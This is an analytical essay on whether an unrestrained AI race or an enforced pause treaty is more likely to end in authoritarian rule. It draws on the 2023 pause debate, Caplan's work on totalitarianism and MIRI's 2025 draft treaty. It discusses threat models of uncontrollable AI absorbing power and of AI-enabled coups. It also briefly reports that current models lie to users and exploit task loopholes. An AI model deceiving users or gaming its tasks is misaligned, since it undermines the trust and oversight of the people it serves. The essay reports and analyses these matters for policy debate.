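# Does an unrestrained AI race carry a greater risk of authoritarian rule than a treaty to pause it?

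## The charge against an AI pause and the reply to it

In an AI pause, governments use laws or treaties to halt the development of more capable general AI systems, either for a set period or indefinitely. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The governments of the United States and China have so far refused to slow AI by regulation, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Calls for a pause have still grown. In September 2026, David Krueger, who teaches AI at the University of Montreal, called for an "immediate, indefinite, international moratorium" in The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely,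 2026) cites a poll from early October which found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast.

Some people who think AI is dangerous still object to a pause. They argue that an effective pause would need an enforcer with powers that no free society should hand over, and that the enforcer might never give them back. Pause advocates reply that the race carries the greater risk of authoritarian rule, because it could give a government, a faction or a company tools of control that no earlier tyrant had.

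### What a pause would involve

Training frontier models, the most capable at any given time, takes a huge amount of computing power, most of it from specialised chips, which gives governments something physical to regulate. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander's account of a 2023 debate on pausing AI, lists what the participants agreed a successful pause would need. Governments would ban training runs above some threshold of computing power, monitor high-performance chips at home, and refuse to export them to countries that stayed out of the pause. Smaller models would stay legal, perhaps under a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration.

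Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put a version of this into a bill in September 2026. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence (ASI), roughly AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all thinking tasks, and freeze the most advanced models until a new federal department has staff and safety rules. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), companies building advanced AI would need a federal charter and would have to open their systems, staff and facilities to regulators. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

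A third design enforces the pause through hardware. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed that factories stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models but are impractical for training. Members of the group argue in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that the supply chain has few enough chokepoints for this to work, such as ASML, the Dutch firm that alone sells the most advanced chip-printing machines. They concede that someone training a small model on one computer might escape detection. But going well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years, and the evader would have to disguise that work as something else.

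Little of this would affect ordinary people, at least at first. But Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who co-wrote the proposal, told Nautilus that the chips could be set to run only approved models. Whoever kept the list of approved models would decide which new AI everyone else could use.

### Why critics call it authoritarian

Critics mostly worry about how enforcement would expand. Nobody can train a good model on a laptop today, but training methods get more efficient and chips get faster every year. A fixed compute limit therefore allows more capable models each year, and a government that wants to prevent this has to keep lowering the limit until it covers the computers people own at home. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, imagines regulators pushing the limit back to 1990s computers and then to punch cards. Matthew Barnett, one of the debaters, adds that a ban on AI can have no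 exceptions, because stopping training in the United States achieves little if a laboratory can do it in Switzerland. A rule that covers more devices every year and that no country can opt out of looks a good deal like a global police power, and Nora Belrose, another debater, thought that a successful pause would involve some degree of global tyranny.

Critics also charge that a pause could let leading AI firms capture their domestic regulator. Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* accuses the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting a cartel and "a U.N. for AI" under unaccountable experts, but Dossier is a partisan newsletter guessing at their motives. National Review's editors, quoted in The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*, make an argument that doesn't depend on motives: the leading firms gain if government entrenches them "as virtual utilities".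 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports deliberate pacing but has also warned against concentrating oversight in a handful of companies.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for a ban on superintelligence, respond to the charge in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* They argue that states already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. The ban they want would bind governments as well as companies. Their best argument addresses the critics' own concern about intrusive enforcement. Enforcement is easy now, they argue, because frontier training needs so many chips, but it will become more intrusive with every year of delay.

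That works as long as the ban also stops chips and algorithms from improving. The nuclear comparison is weaker here, because enriching uranium takes a plant that an inspector can visit, while research on algorithms takes people and, for much of the work, fairly ordinary computers. Policing that research comes closer to policing what people study and publish.

Alexander thinks the worry about world dictatorship is "silly". He argues that global treaties fail because countries don't sign them or don't keep them, and that even voters who dislike AI would turn against a ban that covered their gaming computers. Barnett replies that if strict enforcement is so implausible, advocates shouldn't be pushing for an indefinite pause. Both may be right, in which case the risk of tyranny from a pause would be low mainly because the pause would collapse.

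### The reply and its three parts

The first part concerns surveillance. Secret police have always needed people to listen, read and follow, and could never afford enough of them. Anthony Aguirre, who argues against building human-level general AI, asks in *Keep the Future Human* what mass surveillance would mean if each person had a watcher "faster and cleverer than themselves".

The second is a coup. Someone who wants to seize a state normally needs soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse or report the plot. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power using AI systems in place of those people. The third is monopoly, in which one company, or a few, gains control of the AI on which the economy and the government depend, and the rest of society loses its means of bargaining with them.

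Quintin Pope, another participant in the 2023 debate, accepts much of this. According to Astral Codex Ten, he sees centralised power as the biggest threat from AI, because AIs may be more loyal henchmen than humans and may let people convert money and political power into intelligence more efficiently. Yet he opposes regulation that concentrates AI in a few supposedly safer companies, and favours rules that help small laboratories catch up. So someone can accept every premise of the reply and still reject a pause if they expect it to centralise power.

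There is another gap between the premises and the conclusion, because a pause stops new frontier models but leaves existing ones running. Under the inference-only scheme, a government could keep using approved models to watch its citizens. The reply is therefore weaker for dangers posed by software already on sale than for those that require AI nobody has built yet.

### Two meanings of "uncontrolled AI"

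Advocates on this side often warn of "uncontrolled" AI. The word can mean AI that no public authority regulates, leaving companies to build what they like and sell it to whom they like, or AI that nobody can direct or stop. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, means the second in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (2026). Miotti describes swarms of autonomous systems "which no human can control" and which could overpower governments.

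AI helps a human tyrant carry out surveillance, stage a coup or hold a monopoly only if it does what its owners tell it. A misaligned AI system instead pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. In the subtitle of a later essay, *Control Inversion*, quoted on the *Executive summary* page of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre claims that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". If that is correct, a dictator who wins the race ends up as powerless as everyone else.

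This limits how strongly one person can make both warnings. If someone puts the chance that ASI will obey its owners at 10%, then the chance that a tyrant uses an obedient ASI to take lasting power cannot exceed 10%, however power-hungry the owners are. Someone who is optimistic about making AI obedient has much more reason to fear the tyrant. The reply should therefore persuade optimists about alignment more than Miotti, though the optimists mostly oppose a pause.

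The two dangers don't exclude each other entirely. A ruler could entrench himself with weaker AI that does obey and later lose control of a stronger system.

### Four quantities to compare

Resolving the dispute requires estimating the risk of lasting tyranny and the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI, both under a race and under an enforced pause.

| | Unrestrained race | Enforced pause |
|---|---|---|
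| Lasting tyranny | Whoever commands obedient AI takes power and keeps it | The enforcing institution, or whoever captures it, keeps its powers for good |
| Misalignment catastrophe | Developers build a system that nobody can control | Evaders build one in secret, or development resumes before it is safe |

The reply claims only that a race carries a greater risk of tyranny than a pause. Whether to pause also depends on the risk of misalignment catastrophe. Suppose a race carries a 10% risk of tyranny and a 20% risk of misalignment catastrophe, and a pause carries 15% and 5%. On these invented figures the reply is false, yet the pause cuts the total risk from 30% to 20%, if the two outcomes are equally bad and don't overlap.

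Some critics think a pause would make misalignment more likely. They argue that chips would keep improving while training stood still, so capability would jump suddenly when the pause ended, leaving no time to correct mistakes. If a pause cut the risk of tyranny from 10% to 5% but raised the risk of misalignment from 5% to 15%, the pause would be a mistake even though the reply was true.

The Week reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the risk of catastrophe under a race above 10% within a decade, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI puts it at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, has said 10–20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. These are guesses about human extinction, over different periods. Estimates of the risk of tyranny are scarcer, and most of the argument about them goes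 back to one essay on how tyrannies end.

### What ended past tyrannies

Lock-in is a political order so secure that nobody can remove it for a very long time. In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asked whether a totalitarian regime could achieve it. By totalitarian he means governments that tried to remake human behaviour altogether, as in Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and Maoist China, and that killed far more people than staying in power required.

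None of the three dictators, Hitler, Stalin and Mao, fell to a popular revolt. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and only military defeat removed him. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and Caplan points out that their power was very secure even while they were starving millions. Their systems were undone by their successors. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Gorbachev lost control of his moderate reforms, and Deng Xiaoping allowed markets again. These new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

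They were unwilling largely because senior officials had seen richer and freer countries at first hand and lost faith in their own. A regime can shut out foreign influences, as Albania did, but then it stops learning and falls behind until its neighbours can overwhelm it. Caplan calls the outside world a "safety valve", and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likewise argues against world government on the ground that the example of freer societies pushes oppressive ones to liberalise.

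He admits that the evidence is thin, since the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc amounts to about one data point. It also concerns only the most extreme regimes. He notes that ordinary authoritarian governments have lasted much longer, because many of them deliver tolerable prosperity and have less to fear from comparison with other countries. A dictatorship that came out of an AI race might well be of this milder, more durable kind.

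Caplan saw two ways to remove the checks. One is technology that solves the problem of succession. He thought better surveillance wouldn't do this, because the post-Stalin Soviet Union kept people in fear by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year, and cameras do little to expose secret sceptics inside the party. He worried more about brain scans and genetic tests that could screen such people out, and about life extension for the leader. His argument weakens the surveillance part of the reply, since he thought surveillance makes tyranny harsher without making it last. But it supports the part about coups. Though AI is not among his examples, a ruler who replaced his officials with systems that obey him would have far fewer potential Gorbachevs around him.

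The other way is world government, which closes the safety valve by leaving no country outside it. Caplan guessed there was a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 more. His guess drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. The relative sizes of these guesses are more useful than the exact figures.

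Critics of a pause can cite the route to totalitarianism that Caplan feared most. Countries set up a global agency against a shared danger (his example is environmental), the agency needs control over much of domestic policy to do its job, and it gradually grows into a political union. Critics can make the same argument about an agency that controls AI chips. Caplan adds that the risk of totalitarianism rises whenever a large movement comes to believe in a grave danger that only great sacrifice can avert, and opponents of a pause see the campaign for it in much this way. But an AI treaty leaves every signatory in existence, and by Caplan's own numbers a world that keeps its separate countries is the safe one. Critics therefore have to give reasons, beyond the fear itself, to believe that the agency would grow into a government.

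Pause advocates can cite a footnote in which Caplan discusses a 2006 paper by Nick Bostrom, one of the book's editors. Bostrom suggested that a breakthrough in a field such as AI could let one nation or bloc subjugate the rest, which would reduce the number of countries to one without anyone's consent. Caplan thought this highly implausible because modern communications would prevent the first mover from keeping its monopoly long enough. That was a reasonable view of technologies that rivals can copy, but it is less convincing if AI systems come to improve themselves and the leader's advantage grows faster than rivals can catch up. The risk of tyranny from a race depends heavily on whether rivals can catch up.

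The essay is also relevant to the bottom row of the table. Caplan argues that totalitarian regimes are bad at noticing disasters because bringing bad news is close to disloyalty. Stalin, for example, ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A tyranny in charge of dangerous AI would probably learn of the danger late, so whichever path makes tyranny more likely also makes a misalignment catastrophe more likely. Caplan accepts that a slight chance of totalitarianism would be worth taking if only decisive action could save humanity, but he doubts that people who claim this are often right.

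## The 2023 AI Pause Debate and its estimates of tyranny

Critics of a pause seldom estimate how likely it is to end in tyranny. Nora Belrose did in September 2023, in the comments under her contribution to a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The participants agreed that AI could be dangerous but on little else. According to Scott Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten, the organisers couldn't find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause, although many participants had signed the open letter asking for one. The participants thought six months was too short to achieve much and would mostly burden the companies that cared about safety. Rob Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, wanted a long pause under a multilateral agreement because, he argued, nobody has much idea how to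 make smarter-than-human AI reliable. Belrose opposed any pause.

### Belrose's two objections

Belrose, who studied the internal workings of neural networks at the research group EleutherAI, is optimistic about alignment. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023), she argues that researchers learn to control AI by trying methods on capable models and correcting what goes wrong, and that a pause would leave them with nothing better than GPT-4 to test methods on. She also expects a large, sudden jump in capability when a pause ends. The price-performance of chips doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021, and at that rate chips would offer 16 times as much performance per dollar after a ten-year pause.

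She has two more objections to a global pause, and she thinks either would be enough on its own. One is that governments almost certainly won't agree to it. Each country would gain a great deal by staying out, or by signing and carrying on in secret, and all of them would have to become convinced within a few years that alignment is as hard as the pessimists believe. She doesn't think the ban on chemical weapons is an encouraging precedent, because general AI would be far more useful than chemical weapons and probably more powerful than nuclear ones. She expects governments to rush to build it, as they did with the atomic bomb.

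Her other objection applies if she is wrong about that. She writes that the global government needed to enforce a ban "would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny", which she considers an existential catastrophe in itself. She makes this claim in one sentence and refers readers to two other contributions for the argument.

Many readers thought the two objections contradicted each other, so Belrose added a note at the top of the essay to explain that they don't. Someone can think that a global pause is unlikely to happen and also that it would risk tyranny if it did. The more feasible a pause becomes, the more that second objection matters, and feasibility has changed since 2023. A pause advocate writing in *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* thinks that some pause or slowdown "seems pretty likely" after the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though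 a slowdown would fall far short of an enforced global ban.

Belrose's tyranny objection applies only to the ban. In the same comments, she supported both rules that apply when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities and a proposal to make developers liable for AI that runs out of control. She called slowing AI in general "a more reasonable position" than a moratorium.

### How a temporary pause becomes indefinite

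*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Matthew Barnett, 2023), one of the two contributions she cites, gives the argument in full. Barnett estimates a 10% to 50% chance of a long ban, meaning legal restrictions with no fixed end date that delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with no regulation. The estimate covers all such bans, whether or not they are tyrannical.

Some of the earlier moratoriums that Barnett examines ended quickly, such as the halt that scientists called in 1974 on splicing DNA from different organisms. Others became law. A 1958 halt to nuclear tests above ground led to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, and many countries' bans on cloning humans may never end. Germany suspended some of its nuclear power programme for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the suspension grew into a plan to close every plant. Regulation can also hold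 back a technology without banning it. American companies may legally build nuclear plants, yet the country's nuclear capacity has been flat since 1990, partly because regulators can keep tightening the rules.

He expects governments to extend an AI pause by default. To lift it, someone would have to show that the next systems are safe. But many pause advocates worry most about an AI that hides its intentions, and nobody knows how to prove that a system isn't doing this. Ending the pause would also become more frightening each year, as the likely jump in AI capabilities grew. People who feared for their jobs would have their own reasons to defend the ban.

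Barnett thinks a ban kept up for decades would need a police state because training keeps getting cheaper. He infers from an estimate of the human brain's computing power that training a human-level AI may eventually need only about 10^24 FLOP (single arithmetic operations), which cost around $1 million in 2023. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. Even if an international ban on chips made them eleven times as expensive, ordinary progress could cancel the increase in about a decade.

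Algorithms may improve faster still. One estimate for computer vision, with wide uncertainty, is that the computation needed for a given result halves every nine months. If that held for AI in general, a training run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $100,000 in ten years on the same chips. Small experiments and published papers produce much of this progress, so Barnett expects a lasting ban to restrict free speech. He illustrates the end point with Nick Bostrom's scenario in which every citizen must wear a "freedom tag" around the neck that streams video and sound to monitoring stations. He expects the damage to outlast the pause, noting that East Germans still vote for socialist politicians more often than West Germans do.

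The precedents support Barnett's claim that pauses last. They support his claim about a police state much less, since the test ban has held for sixty years without one. Barnett answers that a country that breaks an AI ban could become immensely rich. He compares it with tax havens, which survive despite most governments wanting to get rid of them, because each haven profits from being one. That is a good reason to expect some countries to break an AI ban. But governments haven't built a world police force to close the tax havens. They would build one for AI only if they were willing to make almost any sacrifice to keep the pause, and Barnett doesn't show that they would be.

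Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, describes an outcome between collapse and a police state. He writes that California has practically banned building houses by making it a nuisance, without anything like a police state, and that similar obstruction might slow progress in chips and algorithms for decades. Barnett replied that zoning did require an intrusive expansion of government power, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1926. Alexander still thinks slow obstruction is more likely than a global police state, unless an AI does something so alarming that every government overreacts.

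Barnett would accept a global police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he thought the arguments for expecting one were abstract and that GPT-4's grasp of ordinary morality counted against them.

### Where the 30–40% comes from

Barnett gives no probability of tyranny. Belrose gives one in an exchange with David Manheim. Manheim wanted an international regulatory regime and said she was attacking a temporary pause that nobody had proposed. Like Yudkowsky and Soares later, he pointed out that nuclear treaties had not led to a world dictatorship. He also told her that she couldn't object on the grounds of tyranny if she expected the regulatory efforts to fail.

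She replied on 21 September 2023 that, if the efforts did work, the chance of tyranny was "quite high (ballpark 30-40%)". She put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misalignment at 1–2%. In her calculation, tyranny was therefore the largest effect of an enforced global pause, followed by the danger of a sudden jump in capability and then by any gain to alignment research.

The comment appears under Belrose's name in the thread and on her forum profile, so its authorship isn't in doubt. In later comments on the profile, she doesn't revise the tyranny figure or explain it further, and she still argues that future AIs will be "much more aligned than humans" because people will have much more control over them. In a podcast interview, Machine Learning Street Talk's *AI Development, Safety, and Meaning*, she also disputes the idea that advanced AI will pursue dangerous goals of its own.

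Manheim then asked what Belrose meant by the efforts working. It could mean a new international body with military powers that monitors and stops chip production, or an ordinary treaty whose members inspect one another. Belrose answered that her figure allowed for the treaty, but that a working pause would very likely need global governance, which was the main way tyranny came about in her model.

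Her answer is more reasonable than it may look, because she is considering only pauses that hold. To take an invented example, if nine in ten attempts were ordinary treaties with a 2% chance of success, and one in ten created a powerful world body with a 60% chance, the world body would run about three quarters of the successful pauses. Her estimate therefore depends on a judgement that ordinary treaties would fail. Anyone who thinks that mutual inspection could work, as Manheim does, should put the chance of tyranny much lower.

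As a rough illustration, suppose Belrose gives a 90% chance that a working pause has a world body behind it, and a 1% risk of tyranny under a treaty alone. To reach 35% overall, she must put the risk under a world body at about 39%. Someone who accepts both of those risks but puts the chance of a world body at only 20% gets a total of about 9%, roughly a quarter of her estimate.

### The break-even calculation

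After the debate, Manheim concluded, with some credit to Belrose, that the two sides disagreed mostly about predictions, not values. If so, it helps to compare the predictions to see which one decides the question.

The midpoints of Belrose's ranges are 35% for tyranny under an enforced pause and 1.5% for a misalignment catastrophe in a race. As before, this comparison assumes that the two catastrophes are equally bad and don't overlap. It also assumes, in the pause's favor, that a pause removes the misalignment risk completely. The pause carries a total risk of 35%, and the race carries 1.5% plus its own risk of tyranny, which Belrose doesn't estimate. The pause is therefore better only if the race carries more than a 33.5% risk of tyranny.

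In general, the race's risk of tyranny has to exceed this threshold:

threshold = tyranny under the pause + misalignment under the pause − misalignment in the race

| Inputs | Tyranny, pause | Misalignment, race | Misalignment, pause | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of Belrose's ranges | 35% | 1.5% | 0% | 33.5% |
| Her lowest figure for tyranny | 30% | 1.5% | 0% | 28.5% |
| Her highest figure for tyranny | 40% | 1.5% | 0% | 38.5% |
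| Her lowest figure for misalignment | 35% | 1% | 0% | 34% |
| Her highest figure for misalignment | 35% | 2% | 0% | 33% |
| Pause leaves misalignment risk unchanged | 35% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 35% |
| Pause raises misalignment risk to 5% | 35% | 1.5% | 5% | 38.5% |
| Alexander's figure for AI destroying the world | 35% | 20% | 0% | 15% |
| Ordinary treaty usually enough | 9% | 1.5% | 0% | 7.5% |

A one-point change in any input shifts the threshold by the same amount, so the inputs on which people differ most matter most. Within Belrose's own ranges, that input is the risk of tyranny under a pause. Moving it from one end of her range to the other shifts the threshold by ten points, while doing the same with misalignment shifts it by one. On her numbers, almost no progress in alignment research during a pause could make up for the risk of tyranny.

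Estimates of misalignment risk vary at least as much from person to person. Alexander's estimate of about 20% lowers the threshold to 15%. For anyone who puts the risk above 35% and thinks a pause would remove it, a pause is the better choice even if a race could never produce a tyrant. Marcus Williams's estimate is 70%, so people with estimates like his don't need the reply to favor a pause.

Caplan's guesses offer a loose check on the tyranny figure. Belrose's 30–40% is higher than even his 25% for a world with a single country, although countries might well survive a pause. If the formula uses his 0.1% for a world that keeps its countries, even her 1.5% misalignment risk is enough to justify the pause, however the race affects politics. His guesses are for a tyranny lasting a thousand years, and a shorter one would be more likely. Still, the gap between 0.1% and 35% comes almost entirely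 from whether the enforcer becomes a world government.

The assumption that tyranny is as bad as extinction has a modest effect on the threshold, because Belrose estimates so little misalignment risk to weigh against the risk of tyranny. If tyranny is half as bad as extinction, the threshold falls from 33.5% to 32%, and if it is a tenth as bad, the threshold falls to 20%.

Her belief that a pause will probably fail doesn't alter the threshold either, provided that a failed attempt does no harm. A 5% chance of success scales down the added risk of tyranny and the avoided risk of catastrophe equally. But she thinks a failed attempt would hand the lead to less careful countries and sour relations with them. Suppose an enforced pause would cut total risk by 10 points and has a 10% chance of coming about. If each failed attempt adds more than about 1.1 points of risk, campaigning for the pause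 raises total risk on average, even if its advocates are right about tyranny.

### The missing estimate of tyranny from a race

Belrose's calculation leaves out any tyranny that a pause would prevent. She counts the whole 30–40% against pausing, which is right only if a race carries no risk of tyranny. Her phrase "the chance of tyranny" reads more naturally as the total risk under a pause, but she may have meant that a pause would add 30–40 points to the existing risk. That would be a much stronger claim, and it would make the reply false by assumption.

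This omission is strange because the second essay she cites in support, by Quintin Pope, argues that AI tends to centralise power even without a pause. She worries about concentrated power only as a result of a pause, which she says would cause a sudden jump that leaves one or a few AI systems far ahead of the rest. Her optimism about alignment makes the omission more serious. She estimates only a 1–2% chance that AI will escape human control, so in nearly all the futures she expects, whoever owns the most powerful AI can use it as they like.

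Belrose could answer that nobody will get far enough ahead. In the thread, she leans towards letting developers publish their models' weights, the trained parameters that anyone with the hardware can then run, partly because this would spread capabilities more widely. If that works, the race's risk of tyranny could be well under 33.5%. Neither she nor Barnett estimates that risk. Forethought, a research organisation, has since tried to estimate part of it, the probability of a coup carried out with AI.

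Anyone who defends the reply while accepting Belrose's other figures must therefore believe that an unrestrained race has at least a one-in-three chance of ending in lasting tyranny, which is a strong claim. It is easier to dispute her 35%, as Manheim did, because she offered it as a rough estimate and never showed how she reached it.

Neither of her figures comes with a time period, which matters a lot for the risk of tyranny under a pause. Barnett's argument for a police state relies on training becoming cheap, which takes years or decades. A five-year pause should therefore carry a much lower risk than a fifty-year pause, and 35% can't be right for both. Barnett would reply that nobody can promise a pause will end after five years.

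A very long pause carries another risk that the calculation leaves out. Alexander thinks that without AI there is a more than 50% chance that humanity will die out or decline severely within a century, with engineered pandemics and rising totalitarianism among the causes. On that view, a world that never builds advanced AI could become a tyranny for ordinary political reasons, even if enforcing the pause played no part. The figure is a guess, and he doesn't say how much of it comes from tyranny. But it counts only against a pause that lasts for generations, and Alexander was willing to consider a short one.

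## The 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Manheim had asked Belrose whether a working pause would mean a new world body with military powers or an ordinary treaty whose members inspect one another. In late 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, drafted the treaty they think a working pause would need. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with commentary. The researchers call their numbers guesses and concede that governments don't yet have the political will to sign.

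The draft treaty has features of both options. Every country would continue to exist and there would be no world army, but any member would be allowed to attack a data centre where that member believes someone is building ASI.

### Two governments in charge

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its only founding members. It could admit others later. The council would act by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of a technical body made up of the inspectors and engineers who run the system from day to day. The council could also recall the technical body's director-general, who would serve a four-year term, renewable once. In an emergency, the director-general could act alone to change the compute limits or the boundaries of forbidden research, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

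Other countries could suggest amendments, but the council could ignore them, and its own amendments would take effect as soon as its members agreed. Two governments could therefore rewrite the obligations of every other signatory.

The vetoes make it hard for either power to turn the system against the other, which is a safeguard against a single world ruler, but they do not protect the citizens of either country. They also put the two founders partly above the rules. Inspecting a suspicious site requires consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory. The council also reviews military strikes after the fact, and on the most natural reading, a finding against either country would need that country's own vote. Scher and colleagues compensate by letting both countries run their own intelligence efforts alongside the technical body, which must share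 everything it learns with both governments.

The consensus requirement also lets either government block any loosening of the limits. The institute counts this as a strength because it protects the treaty from short-term pressure, but it is also the mechanism Barnett fears when he predicts that governments will extend a pause by default.

### What the coalition could do

| Area | Rule in the draft | Who decides |
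|---|---|---|
| Training | No run above 10^24 FLOP, and approval in advance for any run above 10^22 | American and Chinese inspectors at the site, either of whom can refuse |
| Chips | Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s goes into a declared, monitored facility | The technical body, which must also approve transfers |
| Chip factories | Monitoring of production, with a possible cap on yearly output | The council |
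| Research | No work that makes general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train | The technical body draws the boundary, and national agencies punish violations |
| Violators | Sanctions, loss of hardware, sabotage or military strikes | The council, or a single member state acting on credible evidence |

The draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the frontier of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art that August, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by the middle of the year. Those models would stay in use, partly because many developers have published the weights and nobody can recall them. The draft would only cap their further training at 10^23 FLOP. For a new model trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to show inspectors all the code and data, use only techniques on an approved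 list, and stop if the technical body ordered it.

The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI work. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own enough of them to break the chip rule. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Smaller clusters would move into monitored buildings, where their owners could use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors could install cameras there, meter the power and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that it was declared honestly. If they couldn't confirm what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

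The draft also allows hardware that lets the council disable chips remotely, which may be its most important power for the argument about tyranny. Shutting off a data centre today would hurt one company and its customers, but if an economy relied on AI for most office work, a government able to disable the chips could threaten the whole country.

Enforcement begins with sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. As a last resort, members may sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by military force, even in a country that never joined. They must keep the action proportionate and explain it publicly, and they may not use it to bring about regime change or take territory. But a member can decide for itself that the evidence is credible and act on it, and the others promise not to retaliate. Under the draft, any unauthorised development beyond the training limits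 is also presumed to aim at artificial superintelligence, which makes a strike easier to justify.

A country can leave with twelve months' notice, but it must first hand over or destroy its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines, so leaving does not free it from the limits. The draft leaves Caplan's safety valve open, because members could still learn from neighbours with better courts or freer newspapers. However, no outsider could offer a different policy on AI. This loss is much smaller than the one Caplan feared from a single world state, which is a reason to put the treaty's risk of tyranny well below Belrose's 30–40%.

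### The authors' answer to the charge

Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse centralised AI infrastructure, monitored training and the tracking of researchers, but argue that the current path carries "far greater authoritarianism risk". An ASI that does what its owners want could give them unrivalled economic, military or technological power. They expect a private company to build it, possibly with government agencies and with little public oversight, leaving perhaps 1–10 people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. Few mechanisms would then prevent permanent authoritarian rule. They argue that a treaty would give societies time to build institutions that could handle such a technology.

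The institute suggests three safeguards for the powers that governments would gain at home: shared control among several countries, a narrow definition of each power, and transparency. It also points out that most of these powers have precedents. The US government already controls exports, inspects nuclear facilities, restricts the publication of nuclear research and conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans. The surveillance example won't reassure many critics, since it is the kind of thing they are worried about.

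The articles contain more specific protections than this answer mentions:

- Inspectors can't take storage devices or data away from a training site, and the technical body logs its staff's access to the data.
- A researcher's home government may supervise interviews by foreign officials.
- A country faces at most 20 surprise inspections a year, unless the council changes the number.
- Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, remains legal.
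- Whistleblowers and their families can claim asylum abroad.

Most of these safeguards protect the secrets of states and companies. The whistleblower clause protects individuals, but only those who report violations of the treaty or other activities that risk human extinction. An official who revealed that the new research agency was spying on the government's critics might not qualify, because the treaty doesn't forbid such spying. Extending the clause to cover abuses of the treaty's own powers would be a simple improvement, and would address the charge of authoritarianism more directly than any of the listed safeguards.

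The draft has no tribunal for individuals either. Researchers can ask the technical body to clarify or change the boundary of forbidden work, but anyone penalized would have to rely on their own country's courts. That might be adequate where courts are independent, but it would be little help in China, one of the two countries that would run the system.

### The argument needs an ASI that obeys

The reply in general, including the danger of 1–10 rulers, depends on an ASI that follows orders. Scher and colleagues state this condition, but elsewhere in the paper they argue that developers aren't on track to solve alignment before the first ASI. Current models already lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts, and Scher and colleagues expect harder problems as systems become more capable.

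The institute's researchers don't estimate how likely an obedient ASI is. Suppose they gave it a 5% chance, and a 50% chance that its owners would use it to take lasting power. The race would then carry a 2.5% risk of tyranny by this route. If "far greater" means at least five times greater, the treaty's risk can't be more than 0.5%, which is a very confident claim about a regime with remote off-switches and a two-member council. An optimist who puts the chance of obedience at 90%, with the same chance of misuse, gets a 45% risk from the race, and the treaty's risk could be up to 9%.

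The claim works better as a dilemma. If an artificial superintelligence disobeys, it may kill everyone, and if it obeys, it serves the few people who own it. Both are reasons not to build it yet, whichever is more likely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute comes close to this argument when it writes that people who don't worry about misalignment may still support a halt.

Their case for the treaty doesn't depend on the claim about authoritarianism. They think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a ban. By the break-even formula, a treaty that removed that 10% would be worth having as long as its own risk of tyranny was below 10%, even if a race could never produce a tyrant.

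Some of the listed dangers, such as mass surveillance and police-state oppression, may need only weaker models that follow orders. The treaty would stop anyone from training better models for those purposes, but not from using the existing ones.

The paper also doesn't explain its figure of 1–10 people, which assumes that one project gets far ahead. Yet the paper estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A lead that short would make someone a dictator only if the ASI could stop every rival project from finishing, which is possible if AI systems improve themselves very quickly but is far from certain.

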